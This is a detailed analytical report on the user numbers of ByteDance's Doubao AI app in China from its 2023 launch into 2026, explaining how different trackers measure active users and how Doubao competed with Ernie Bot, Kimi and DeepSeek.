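# Doubao's user base and its lead among Chinese consumer AI apps in early 2026

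## What Doubao is and how AI apps are counted in China

Doubao is a free AI assistant that ByteDance, a Beijing technology company, released in China in August 2023. People can type to it, talk to it or show it pictures, and it can answer questions, write text, and make images and short videos. The name means a steamed bun filled with bean paste. ByteDance also uses the name for the AI models that run the app, which it sells to other businesses, so a headline about Doubao may refer to either, but the user figures are for the app. QuestMobile, a Chinese data firm, ranked it first among the country's AI apps in December 2025, with 155 million weekly users against 81.6 million for DeepSeek, an assistant from the Hangzhou AI company of the same name.

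ByteDance is best known outside China for TikTok. Its two large apps in China are Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and Toutiao, a news app that uses an algorithm to pick articles for each reader. Douyin gives ByteDance a very large audience for an AI assistant. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the state body that runs the .cn domain, reports on internet use twice a year. According to its 57th report, *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), 1.07 billion people in China, or 95.4% of internet users, watched short videos in the second half of 2025. Growth figures from QuestMobile that CNNIC reprints imply that in December 2025 people spent only about 1% as much time in generative AI apps as in short-video apps.

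Doubao leads in a separate market, because the main American chatbots are not available in mainland China. This was still true in July 2026, when the Financial Times asked the American companies about their Chinese customers. OpenAI said it gives no direct access to its models in China, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the newspaper's investigation. Google said its AI products operate in Hong Kong and Singapore. Anthropic bars Chinese companies and their foreign offices altogether. OpenAI may block or suspend accounts used from places not on its list, according to its *ChatGPT Supported Countries*.

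Those who get around the barrier are mostly companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that both American firms supply the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, named ByteDance itself among the firms that reportedly reached Anthropic's Claude through indirect channels. This access does not extend ChatGPT or Claude to ordinary Chinese users' phones, so it should hardly affect a ranking of consumer apps.

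Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must file their services with the internet regulator, and CNNIC counted 748 such filings by the end of 2025. An earlier CNNIC survey, reported by China Daily (2025), found that more than 90% of users choose domestic models first. This is weak evidence that users prefer domestic models, since few respondents could easily have used foreign ones.

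### Daily, weekly and monthly users

An app's daily active users are the different users who open it at least once in a day. Weekly and monthly active users are counted the same way over a week or a month, so someone who opens the app every day in March adds one to March's monthly figure. In practice, "user" usually means a device or an account, so a person with two phones can count twice and a family that shares a tablet can count once.

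One app can truthfully report three very different numbers. Take an invented app with 38 users over a month of exactly four weeks:

| How often they open the app | Users | Count on any day | Count in any week | Count in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Once a week, each on a different weekday | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Once in the month, each on a different date | 28 | 1 | 7 | 28 |
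| Total | 38 | 5 | 17 | 38 |

The app's owner can announce 5 daily users, 17 weekly users or 38 monthly users. If a rival has 12 users who all open it every day, its count is 12 on every measure. The rival then leads by daily users and the first app leads by weekly and monthly users, so both companies can truthfully claim first place.

Daily figures are also ambiguous, because a company may give its average over a month or its single best day, and the two can be far apart. The choice of measure matters a good deal in a month with a big promotion. If an app hands out gifts one evening and every newcomer leaves the next morning, all of them still count towards that month's total, while a daily figure would show the loss at once and a weekly one within about a week.

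### Who does the counting

Some user figures come from the companies, which choose what to publish and when. Others come from unnamed employees who talk to reporters. Most people rely on trackers, outside firms that estimate app use, for regular figures that measure competing apps the same way.

QuestMobile is the tracker that Chinese and foreign media cite most often for Doubao. It sells databases on app use, advertising and consumer behaviour to companies and investors. It launched its main database, TRUTH, in 2014 and added a version for spotting fast-growing AI products in April 2025. QuestMobile's *Company Profile* lists ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Apple and Meta among its clients. This means that ByteDance, which owns Doubao, and the owners of two of its main rivals, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao, buy data from the firm that ranks their apps. This arrangement is common in audience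 measurement and does not show bias. If QuestMobile favoured one of the three companies, it would risk losing the other two as clients.

QuestMobile's numbers are hard to check. In the profile, the company mentions large data capabilities, data mining and AI algorithms, but doesn't explain how it observes phone use, how many phones it observes, how it extrapolates to the whole country, or how large its errors might be. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether a gap of two or three million users between two apps is real. A gap as wide as the one between Doubao and DeepSeek in December 2025 is much harder to attribute to chance, though a consistent bias in the method could still distort it.

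It is also unclear how closely QuestMobile's "users" correspond to people. The firm counted 1.28 billion internet users in March 2026, according to China Innovation Watch (2026), while CNNIC put the number of people online at 1.125 billion three months earlier. Counting devices or accounts would produce a gap like that, and a looser definition of an internet user might too. CNNIC also reports that 91.8% of individuals are internet users under the International Telecommunication Union's definition, which would be about 1.29 billion people if the figure applies to the whole population.

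Several other trackers publish figures for AI apps. AICPB ranks Chinese and foreign AI apps and websites each month. MoonFox is the data business of Aurora Mobile, a Shenzhen company whose push-notification software runs inside many Chinese apps. Xsignal is a smaller Chinese firm that estimates traffic to AI products.

A fourth firm, iResearch, shows how much the choice of scope can change a ranking. *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026), its monthly report on the leading AI companies, combines use through apps, websites and personal, non-business connections to the models. The report gives an index instead of a headcount. The index is a company's average daily users divided by the average for all the companies on the list, times 100, so a score of 300 means three times the average. Readers can't work out the number of users from the index alone.

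### What counts as an AI app

QuestMobile sorts AI products on phones into categories. An AI-native app is a standalone app built around an AI model, such as Doubao, DeepSeek or Qwen. In-app AI, which QuestMobile calls a plug-in, is an AI function inside an app with another main purpose. Parameter gives Baidu's AI search and the AI functions in Douyin and WeChat as examples. A phone-maker assistant comes installed on the phone, as Xiaomi's and Huawei's do.

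Someone who uses the AI search inside Douyin counts towards in-app AI but not towards Doubao's total, although ByteDance runs both. Usage also varies widely by category. QuestMobile's data in the CNNIC report put average use in December 2025 at 143.2 minutes per user per month for AI-native apps, 34.7 minutes for in-app AI and 5.7 minutes for phone-maker assistants. Someone counted as a user of a phone-maker assistant may have done little more than set an alarm. Time per user for in-app AI had risen 69.6% in a year.

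Even within one category, adding up users does not give market shares, because many people use more than one app. In May 2026, AI-native apps had 499 million monthly users in total, according to QuestMobile figures reported by TechNode (2026). Doubao had 382 million, Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million. These three add up to 679 million, 180 million more than the whole category.

Dividing Doubao's users by the sum for the three apps gives 56%, a figure that would fall with each app added to the sum. Dividing them by the category total gives Doubao's reach, which means that about 77% of the people who used any AI-native app that month used Doubao. Because one person can use several apps, reaches can add up to more than 100%, and for these three apps they total 136%. Neither percentage measures how people divided their time or their questions among the apps. A person who talks to Doubao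 every evening and tried DeepSeek once in May counts as one monthly user of each.

### How many people use generative AI

The best source for the size of the whole market is CNNIC's survey, which counts people instead of devices. CNNIC calls randomly generated mobile and landline numbers to interview residents aged six and over in all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China, then weights the answers to match the population. It puts the largest sampling error for a proportion such as internet penetration at 0.64 percentage points with 95% confidence, or about nine million people across the whole population.

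On this basis, 602 million people, or 42.8% of the population, had used generative AI at least once in the half-year to December 2025, 141.7% more than a year before. China Daily reported that the number rose by 266 million in the first half of 2025, to 515 million. It rose by another 87 million in the second half. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) gave CNNIC's figure for the end of June 2026 as more than 700 million, over half the population. That figure comes from a separate CNNIC report on generative AI, and 王 (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, described it as an estimate.

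The 602 million figure counts anyone with at least one use in half a year, a much looser standard than monthly use, so comparing it with a tracker's weekly count does not give a valid share.

The survey also has some ties to the industry. CNNIC thanks a Douyin company, two Alibaba cloud companies, Tencent's cloud business and Baidu for supporting the report's data, without specifying what each supplied. The count of AI users, however, comes from the telephone interviews.

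Of the people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025, 86.0% used an app, 41.4% an assistant built into their device, 33.7% a website, 24.7% a desktop program and 22.8% a function inside another mobile app. The last figure may well be too low, because someone who reads an AI summary at the top of a page of search results, for example, may not think of that as using AI.

Generative AI users are younger than internet users overall. People aged 19 or under made up 26.4% of AI users but about 18% of internet users, while people over 60 made up 5.1% of AI users and 15.4% of internet users. Those in their twenties made up 21.3% of AI users and those in their thirties 22.0%. But the share of AI users aged 40 or over rose by 4.9 percentage points in six months, to 30.3%. Men and women use generative AI in almost equal numbers.

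Students are the largest occupational group, at 30.1%, ahead of company managers and office staff (16.2%), the self-employed and freelancers (14.2%) and people who are retired or out of work (14.0%). Daily counts may therefore change with the school calendar, which includes a winter holiday over Lunar New Year.

CNNIC found that 76.0% of generative AI users ask it questions, 47.8% make or edit images and video with it, and 37.6% make or edit text. It also found that 32.5% use it for work summaries, meeting minutes and slides, a share that had reached 36% in CNNIC's September 2026 report, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). Around 30% use it as a helper in daily life, about as many use it for entertainment, and only 10.8% write code with it. The number of people in China who use a search engine fell by 96 million during 2025,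 to 782 million, and CNNIC's analysts link the decline to AI search products.

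## August 2023 to December 2024: the launch and the first lead

ByteDance came late to chatbots. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two of ByteDance's biggest Chinese competitors released their own chatbots. Baidu, which runs the country's best-known search engine, launched Ernie Bot in March 2023, and Alibaba launched Tongyi Qianwen soon after. ByteDance set up its first team for large language models, the kind of AI behind these chatbots, only in January 2023, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Gathers Multiple Executives to Increase AI R&D*. The team had about a dozen people and was part of the search department. A year later the chief executive, Liang Rubo, complained to the whole staff that ByteDance had not begun discussing GPT until 2023, although the start-ups then working on such models were founded between 2018 and 2021. Liang also warned that slowness would make ByteDance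 a "mediocre organization", Fortune (2024) reported.

In 2023, ByteDance tried to catch up by ordering more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips and calling Zhu Wenjia back from Singapore, where Zhu had been responsible for TikTok's technology, to lead its work on models. By that summer it had its own language model, Yunque, and was testing a chatbot under the code name Grace. Grace originated in Feishu, ByteDance's workplace app, according to Firstpost's *TikTok owner ByteDance set to launch their own ChatGPT-rival soon*.

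ByteDance began internal testing in June 2023, according to KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead*. Only people with a company email address could log in, and some of them were lukewarm (Jiang, *TikTok owner ByteDance ratchets up internal test of AI chatbot ‘Grace’*). In early August, an employee still called the chatbot "immature" and admitted there were large gaps between it and the best foreign models (TechNode, 2023). ByteDance released it that month anyway. This fits the company's habit, described in Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China’s AI Race* (2026), of designing a product before its models are good enough and expecting them to catch up.

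ByteDance renamed Grace as Doubao in mid-August. It offered a chatbot, help with writing, and English practice on the web and on phones. TechNode (2023) described the launch as an invitation test, while Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Its First Large-scale AI Conversation Product “Dou Bao”* said that users needed no invitation code, so ByteDance may have dropped the restriction within days. At the end of the month, China's internet regulator approved its first group of AI models for public use, from 11 companies and institutions. According to Li (2023), these included both ByteDance and Baidu, though Baidu had shown its chatbot five months earlier.

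In November 2023 ByteDance moved Doubao into Flow, a new division for AI applications. Zhu Wenjia ran the division, and Hong Dingkun, a vice president of technology, led its engineering (Liao and Zhu, 2023, *China’s ByteDance Sets Up New Division Focusing on AI Applications*). Zhu Jun, vice president of product and strategy, took charge of the products. ByteDance transferred staff from Feishu and Douyin, but in early 2024 the product teams for Doubao and Cici, its counterpart for foreign markets, still had only around 50 people, and insiders told reporters that the teams were short-handed.

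A separate team, Seed, develops the models. In early 2025, both Flow and Seed reported directly to ByteDance's founders and had their own rules on pay and performance, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development*.

### Passing Ernie Bot

The earliest user figures come from unnamed insiders, who told the Chinese outlet Tech Planet that Doubao had 2 million monthly users in December 2023 and twice as many in January 2024. ByteDance did not respond to Tech Planet's request for confirmation. The company gave its own figures in May 2024, when Zhu Jun said the app had passed 100 million downloads and had more than 26 million monthly users (Caixin, 2024).

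The first outside evidence of a lead appeared the same month in *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead* (Zhang, 2024), which cited figures from Sensor Tower, an American firm that tracks app downloads and use. Sensor Tower estimated that Doubao had almost 9 million iOS downloads in the year to April 2024, against 8 million for Ernie Bot. It also estimated that Doubao had more than 4 million monthly users on iOS, the most of any Chinese chatbot.

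These estimates leave out Android, which most phones in China use. Google's app store does not operate there, and Sensor Tower did not cover the stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi and other companies that Android users rely on instead. Sensor Tower estimated 9 million downloads, less than a tenth of the 100 million that ByteDance claimed for the app, which was then nine months old. It estimated 4 million monthly users, about 15% of ByteDance's 26 million, although ByteDance's total also includes people using Doubao on computers. Because the estimates cover so small a part of the market, the app that led by one million downloads could easily have trailed across all phones.

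In fact, Ernie Bot was probably still ahead at that point. iResearch's *中国移动互联网AIGC赛道流量报告* (2024), a report on traffic to generative AI apps, counts monthly devices, and its totals are far too large to cover only iPhones. In its data, Doubao did not overtake Ernie Bot until June 2024. By August, Doubao had 31.5 million devices, after growing by an average of 21.0% a month since January, and Ernie Bot had 21.7 million, after growing by 12.6% a month. These figures imply that Doubao had about 8.3 million devices in January and Ernie Bot 9.5 million. The January estimate for Doubao is twice the figure the insiders had given Tech Planet.

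Doubao took the lead earlier in QuestMobile's data, and was already far ahead in June 2024. Peng's *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November* gives QuestMobile's monthly figures for June and November 2024. iResearch's *2024年移动端AI应用场景研究报告* (2025), a later report on how people use mobile AI apps, adds a count for November. All figures below are monthly and in millions.

| Month in 2024 | Tracker | Measure | Doubao | Ernie Bot | Kimi |
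|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Worked back from iResearch | Devices | 8.3 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| June | QuestMobile, in Peng | Users | 27.5 | about 10 | 4.6 |
| August | iResearch | Devices | 31.5 | 21.7 | 4.6 |
| November | iResearch | Devices | 46.9 | 10.8 | 16.8 |
| November | QuestMobile, in Peng | Users | 56 | about 10 | about 22 |

The trackers agree on the apps' ranking in November and roughly on the gaps between them, but they differ widely on Ernie Bot in the summer. iResearch's figures show it losing half its devices between August and November, around the time Baidu renamed it Wenxiaoyan, while QuestMobile's show it flat at about 10 million throughout. Either the app shrank very fast or iResearch overestimated its earlier size.

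iResearch also changed its mind about the whole market. Its first report put all generative AI apps at 61.9 million devices in July 2024, and its second report put the same month at 78.9 million, 27% more. Totals from QuestMobile are no easier to join up. It counted 73.8 million users in March 2024, according to China Internet Watch, but its research director, Chen Yan, said that the total had doubled in the five months to November to reach just over 100 million. That implies only about 50 million in June, so the two totals can hardly cover the same set of apps.

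In December 2024, ByteDance's models were processing more than 4 trillion tokens a day, 33 times as many as at their release in May, according to the company's *8 Key Moments of Doubao Large Models in 2024* (2024). A token is the unit of text or other data that a model handles, often a word or part of one. The total includes use by businesses that rent the models, so it cannot be converted into a number of app users.

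### Kimi's challenge

By the autumn Kimi had replaced Baidu's app as Doubao's nearest competitor. Its developer, Moonshot AI, was a Beijing start-up founded in 2023 that had raised more than $1 billion from backers including Alibaba. Kimi launched in October 2023 and could search the web, process long articles and accept several files at once, which made it useful for study and office work.

Kimi was growing much faster than Doubao, from a far smaller base. iResearch puts its average monthly growth from January to November 2024 at 45.0%, against 18.9% for Doubao. Between August and November, Doubao went from having almost seven times as many devices as Kimi to less than three times as many, though its lead in absolute numbers grew from 27 million devices to 30 million. The comparison with Kimi became less important when DeepSeek took first place from Doubao early in 2025.

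Many people used both Doubao and Kimi. In August 2024 about 556,000 devices ran both apps, 12.1% of Kimi's total. By November the overlap had grown to 5.7 million devices, 34.0% of Kimi's total but only 12% of Doubao's. Kimi was therefore gaining many of its users without taking them from Doubao.

The apps that later became Doubao's main rivals were still small. iResearch counted 3.4 million monthly devices for Alibaba's Tongyi (formerly Tongyi Qianwen) in August 2024, and 1.1 million in November for Tencent's Yuanbao, which had launched in May. QuestMobile estimated that Kunlun Tech's Tiangong fell from 5.6 million monthly users in June to around 4 million in November.

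### How Douyin and Toutiao bring users to Doubao

The usual explanation for Doubao's rise is ByteDance's existing audience. QuestMobile's Chen put Douyin's monthly users at more than 700 million and argued that people who use a company's other products are more likely to try its AI app.

ByteDance can promote Doubao in its own advertising space, between videos on Douyin and between news items on Toutiao. Douyin users who tap a promotion reach a page where they can install the app. A start-up has to buy this space from ByteDance in competition with other advertisers. When ByteDance uses the space itself, it gives up what another advertiser would have paid. That can be a large sum, but ByteDance doesn't have to raise it from investors.

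Pandaily reports that ByteDance used Douyin to promote Doubao in the winter of 2023–24, when the app grew from 2 million to 4 million monthly users. Caixin reports that Douyin sends users to Doubao at lower cost and on a larger scale than rivals can manage. A ByteDance insider later claimed that Doubao had reached 100 million daily users with less marketing money than any other product from the company.

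From the first test in August 2023, people could sign in to Doubao with their Douyin account, which saved Douyin users the small step of creating a new password. They could also use a phone number or an Apple ID, so the shared account was optional. The number of users who would otherwise have given up at the sign-in page is unknown.

Users do some of the promotion themselves by sharing funny Doubao pictures on Douyin, where others see them and can then install the app to make their own. The best example is from 2025, when a photo feature called the "three-frame collage" spread widely and KrASIA credited such tools with millions of downloads a day. There is less evidence for 2024. Doubao's tool for editing pictures by typing a phrase launched only in November, too late to explain most of that year's growth.

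Owning Douyin also gives ByteDance control over its rivals' advertising there. It can refuse an advertisement for Kimi, limit how often people see it or charge more for it. The user counts and spending estimates for 2024 cannot show whether ByteDance did any of this to Kimi or Ernie Bot. Kimi's growth suggests that any obstruction on Douyin did not stop a well-funded competitor from finding users elsewhere.

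Caixin reported in May 2024 that ByteDance also planned to build Doubao into more than 50 of its own apps, including Douyin. This probably made the name familiar, but use inside those apps is in-app AI and doesn't add to the Doubao app's own user count.

The most useful estimate of advertising spending covers July to September 2024, when ByteDance spent about 200 million yuan promoting its AI products and Moonshot spent about 150 million. Jiang reported these figures, from the marketing data firm AppGrowing, in *Chinese AI firms are splurging on ads, report finds*. Chinese AI companies together spent more than 500 million yuan, or $70.2 million. AppGrowing makes its estimates without seeing invoices. It uses company accounts, user numbers and typical advertising prices to estimate what each advertising platform earns, then works out how much of that came from each advertiser. It offers the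 results "for reference" only. ByteDance declined to comment.

ByteDance's 200 million yuan also covers AI products other than Doubao. Even if all of it had gone to Doubao, ByteDance would have spent only about a third more than Moonshot, while Doubao gained 28.5 million monthly users between June and November and Kimi gained about 17 million. The periods don't match exactly, and advertising is only one reason people install an app, but the comparison is consistent with Doubao gaining users more cheaply than Kimi. Doubao's growth still coincided with heavy advertising by ByteDance, which by this estimate was the industry's biggest spender that quarter.

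A large existing audience may have been necessary for growth on Doubao's scale, but it did not guarantee it. Chen named both Baidu and ByteDance as companies with a huge built-in advantage, and gave Baidu's search engine 600 million monthly users, not far short of Douyin's total. Yet in November 2024 Ernie Bot's monthly users equalled less than 2% of Baidu's search audience, while Doubao's equalled about 8% of Douyin's. This difference counts against the view, held by some commentators, that distribution explains almost all of Doubao's success. Counterpoint Research's *How ByteDance Cracked the Code for Consumer AI in China*, for example, concludes that the best distribution beats the best technology.

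### Voice, pictures and no charge

The other common explanation for Doubao's success is its design. Caixin (2025) credited features that combine text, sound and images, as well as traffic from Douyin.

The voice features are well documented, mostly by ByteDance. In July 2024 it announced speech models that could follow a conversation in more than 20 languages and in Chinese dialects, put emotion into a reply and let the user interrupt at any point. The synthetic voice reproduced features of human speech such as accents and swallowed syllables. An August upgrade improved how the voices conveyed feeling, according to ByteDance's *Doubao LLM's Visual Model and Voice Model Upgraded* (2024). These features would probably help people who find typing slow or who speak a regional dialect at home.

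ByteDance also gave the assistant a friendly character. It called Grace, the test version, an "AI partner", and then named the product after a steamed bun. iResearch listed everyday chat and emotional support among Doubao's main functions, along with answering questions, writing and coding. It also listed companionship as a function of Kimi, so companionship was not unique to Doubao.

The August upgrade made the image model better at handling Chinese styles and the relationships between objects in a scene. In November Doubao users got the phrase-based editor, which let them change a picture by describing the edit, and a one-click poster maker. Some of ByteDance's most impressive announcements did not reach the app immediately. In December the company showed a model that could solve a calculus problem from a photograph, but offered it through Volcano Ark, its platform for developers.

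Doubao was free, as were most of its competitors. Of the five leading Chinese chatbots in May 2024, Zhang reported, only Ernie Bot had a paid tier, and it had earned less than $500,000 from subscriptions and in-app purchases since March 2023. Being free may have helped Doubao a little against Ernie Bot, which also had a free version, but it cannot explain why Doubao beat the other three. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, attributed Ernie Bot's decline partly to a lack of meaningful updates, which is at least consistent with how quickly ByteDance was adding features to Doubao.

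It is harder to tell whether these features won users. In November 2024 iResearch asked 800 users of mobile AI apps which functions had made them start using the apps. Greater efficiency at work came first, with 59.2%, while creative functions such as making art or music drew 45.2%. Voice came last among the functions listed, with 32.5%. But the question was about AI apps in general, and more than six in ten respondents had a bachelor's degree, far above the share in the general population. The survey probably missed the older or less educated people for whom a talking assistant might matter most.

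## January to September 2025: DeepSeek takes first place and loses it

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) describes R1 as the first publicly released model to match the reasoning of o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, and says its price to developers was more than 90% lower. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1 and run it on their own computers, so other companies could build it into their products without DeepSeek's help. Consumers could use it for free in DeepSeek's new app.

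DeepSeek was more a research laboratory than a consumer business. Its staff were mainly young graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities, according to a Reuters report that DW (2025) republished in Chinese. In May 2024 its V2 model had started a price war, in which Alibaba's cloud division cut some prices by up to 97%. Two months later, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company did not care about the price war and was focused on artificial general intelligence, AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work.

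DeepSeek's app got its publicity from the news. R1 made investors doubt that the United States would keep its lead in AI, and Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in one day, erasing close to $600 billion of market value, according to Caixin's *Why ByteDance Matters More Than DeepSeek in the Global AI Race* (2026). In China, DeepSeek also became a symbol of the country's rise in AI. It got far more attention without advertising than ByteDance and Moonshot had by spending heavily on ads the previous summer, and anyone could install the app and try the model for free.

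DeepSeek's app had more than 180 million monthly users in February, its first full month, according to QuestMobile (2025). Doubao passed 100 million that month but fell to second place.

The consultancy Roland Berger estimates in *Five key trends in China's generative AI market in 2025* (2025) that DeepSeek gained 100 million new users in seven days. An iResearch report on AI app traffic, *2025年中国AI类App流量分析报告* (李, 2025), put DeepSeek at 18.9 million monthly devices in January and 88.3 million in February, which is hard to reconcile with Roland Berger's figure if that figure covers only the app. The seven-day total may include people who used DeepSeek's website.

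### What DeepSeek's rise did to other apps

Doubao's growth sped up as DeepSeek took first place from it. iResearch counted 48.2 million monthly devices for Doubao in January and 74.1 million in March, a rise of 54%. Doubao had grown by less than 3% in the two months before January, if iResearch used the same method in both of its reports.

The most likely reason is that the news about R1 made people curious about AI apps in general, and many tried more than one. ByteDance also increased its paid promotion of Doubao during this period, according to *中美人工智能赋能产业发展的现状、趋势及政策建议* (许, 2025), a report on Chinese and American AI for the Bank of China's research institute. The two effects are hard to separate because both would have brought new users to Doubao at about the same time.

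李 drew a bolder conclusion from the same numbers, arguing that AI technology has not yet "converged". In 李's view, models still differ so much in ability that a single advance can reorder the market, and a start-up with a breakthrough can replace whatever its rivals have built commercially. DeepSeek's rise supports the first claim, since its app was a few weeks old when it passed Doubao, which ByteDance had been promoting for a year and a half. The claim about replacement is weaker, because Doubao gained 26 million devices as DeepSeek rose and later regained the lead without a breakthrough on the scale of R1.

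Some competitors grew by adopting DeepSeek's model. Tencent's Yuanbao, still a very small app in late 2024, passed 5 million daily users 11 days after Tencent added the model, according to QuestMobile. Nano AI Search, an app from the Chinese software company 360, also added the model and reached a peak of 3.85 million daily users in February. Both entered QuestMobile's top five AI apps. Baidu put the model into its search service, and several carmakers said they would use it in their vehicles' software.

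ByteDance used only its own models in Doubao, so people who wanted R1 had to use another app. That was a disadvantage in February, when R1 was the model most people had heard about, but ByteDance avoided teaching users to see a competitor's model as the best part of its app.

### ByteDance's response

In mid-February 2025, ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a vice president at Google DeepMind, to lead its model team, Seed. It also put its AI research units under a single management, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils Doubao 2.0 AI Model to Tackle Complex Tasks* (2026). New models usually take months to develop, so the reorganisation probably did little to increase Doubao's user numbers that spring.

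The app itself changed sooner, mostly through additions that extended what Doubao already did. *Doubao Leveraged Douyin to Win*, an analysis by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, dates real-time voice conversation in the app to January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 that month, so ByteDance must have been working on the feature before it knew how popular DeepSeek would become. Doubao's picture editor came out even earlier.

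In May, ByteDance added real-time video calls, which let people point their phone's camera at something and talk to the assistant about it. Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app* links Doubao's lead to regular upgrades like this. Li Bangzhu, the founder of the tracker AICPB, told Chow that ByteDance was "very serious" about improving the app, and that its staff kept asking which practical problems people needed to solve, rather than only making the model more capable.

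Use of ByteDance's models rose quickly over the same months. By May they were processing 16.4 trillion tokens a day, 29% more than in April and about four times as many as in December 2024, according to 许. As before, that total includes use by businesses. Reasoning models also produce many more tokens per question than ordinary models because they write out their working, so a fourfold rise in tokens does not mean a fourfold rise in questions or users.

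### How Doubao regained first place

DeepSeek still led in the second quarter. It had 170 million monthly users, 9% fewer than in the first quarter, while Doubao had 130 million, 30% more, according to QuestMobile figures in Tech Edition's *DeepSeek sees sharp decline in chatbot downloads* (2025). The 9% fall implies that DeepSeek had about 187 million users in the first quarter, which is close to its February figure. QuestMobile therefore evidently left January, when the app had only just appeared, out of its average.

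In figures that are probably for June, China Innovation Watch reported that DeepSeek had 162.9 million monthly users and that Doubao had grown 410.7% over the year. QuestMobile counted 27.5 million Doubao users in June 2024, so that growth would bring Doubao to about 140 million, which fits between the second-quarter figure and the one for July.

In August, Doubao had 157 million monthly users, up 6.6% from July, and DeepSeek had 143 million, down 4%, according to the QuestMobile data that Chow reported. The table shows monthly users in millions, with the July figures calculated from those percentages.

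| Period in 2025 | Source | Measure | DeepSeek | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | iResearch, in 李 | Devices | 18.9 | 48.2 |
| February | iResearch, in 李 | Devices | 88.3 | 59.1 |
| February | QuestMobile | Users | over 180 | over 100 |
| March | iResearch, in 李 | Devices | over 100 | 74.1 |
| April to June | QuestMobile, in Tech Edition | Users | 170 | 130 |
| June (probable month) | China Innovation Watch | Users | 162.9 | about 140 |
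| July | Worked back from Chow | Users | about 149 | about 147 |
| August | QuestMobile, in Chow | Users | 143 | 157 |

In February the two trackers' figures differed by a factor of about two for DeepSeek and by less for Doubao. Both trackers showed the same app well ahead of the other, and both apps growing fast.

The month in which Doubao retook the lead is less clear. The July figures put DeepSeek ahead by about two million users, which would mean Doubao passed it in August. Yet Chow wrote that Doubao "remains" the most popular app, and KrASIA's *ByteDance's Doubao widens lead over DeepSeek* also treated its lead as already established. A two-million gap is too small to mean much in QuestMobile's data, and rounding in the published percentages could account for most of it. The two apps were about level in July, and Doubao was 14 million ahead in August.

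Qimai, a firm that tracks app stores, ranked Doubao as the most downloaded app of any kind in August, according to Stock News' *August Mobile App Rankings Reveal ByteDance's Dominance with Top Three Downloads* (2025). Two other ByteDance apps, one for short dramas and one for music, came next. Parameter, citing QuestMobile data, reported that Doubao had 172 million monthly users in September, up almost 10% from August.

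### Where DeepSeek's users went

Between the second quarter and August, DeepSeek lost 27 million monthly users and Doubao gained 27 million. Some of Doubao's new users may have come from DeepSeek. Chow cites QuestMobile data showing that almost 40% of the users who left DeepSeek in May switched to Doubao. Others have since used this figure to explain Doubao's success. Sacra, for instance, cites it as evidence that voice, pictures and promotion through Douyin drew people away from DeepSeek.

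The figure's meaning depends on how QuestMobile defines leaving and switching. Its March 2025 report illustrates the general method with shopping apps. The firm follows the same users from month to month and focuses on those who use two competing apps. For example, it found that 51.4 million people who had used both Taobao and Pinduoduo in January had become loyal Taobao users in February. If QuestMobile treated AI apps the same way, someone who used both DeepSeek and Doubao in May and only Doubao in June could count as having switched, even though Doubao had not gained a user.

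Suppose that 100 people stop using DeepSeek and 40 of them use Doubao the next month. Doubao's total rises by 40 if none of them already used it, but by only 10 if 30 of them did. QuestMobile's percentage is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how much Doubao grew. Overlap on this scale is plausible, because by November 2024 a third of devices running Kimi also ran Doubao.

QuestMobile also found that 59% of the users who left DeepSeek in May moved to Baidu's Ernie Bot in June, according to Tech Edition. If none of them were also among the 40% counted for Doubao, almost nobody would have chosen Yuanbao or Kimi, or given up on AI apps. The two groups must therefore overlap, with many people using both Ernie Bot and Doubao.

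The 59% can hardly refer to Ernie Bot's own app either, because that app had only about 10 million monthly users in late 2024. Tech Edition gives the figure while discussing Baidu's main search app, which includes both Ernie Bot and DeepSeek's models. The search app has hundreds of millions of users, so a large share of any group of Chinese internet users will open it in a given month, whether or not they have just left DeepSeek. The 40% has the same problem. To tell whether leavers were especially drawn to Doubao, one would need to know what share of the people who stayed with DeepSeek also used Doubao. If that share was also about 40%, the figure would only reflect how widely Doubao was used.

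The 40% figure is a share of the people who left DeepSeek, so its meaning depends on how many left. DeepSeek's app had 22.6 million downloads a month in the second quarter, or about 68 million in total, yet it lost around 17 million monthly users. If every download had brought a new user, about 85 million people would have stopped using the app in those three months. The real number must be lower, since some downloads are reinstallations or go to a second phone, but it was probably in the tens of millions. Doubao had heavy turnover too. It had 29.8 million downloads a month, or about 89 million in the quarter, but gained only 30 million monthly users. Some of the people who left Doubao may well have gone to DeepSeek, and the 40% figure doesn't count them.

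Based on this figure, DeepSeek's decline probably helped Doubao to some extent, but the figure does not show how much of Doubao's growth came from DeepSeek or why people moved.

### Why DeepSeek's app lost users

DeepSeek's monthly users fell by only 9%, although some reports in the summer of 2025 made its decline sound like a collapse. The most quoted number was a 72% fall in average monthly downloads, from 81.1 million in the first quarter to 22.6 million in the second. Downloads were almost bound to fall steeply after such a rush, because most people who were curious about the app had already installed it.

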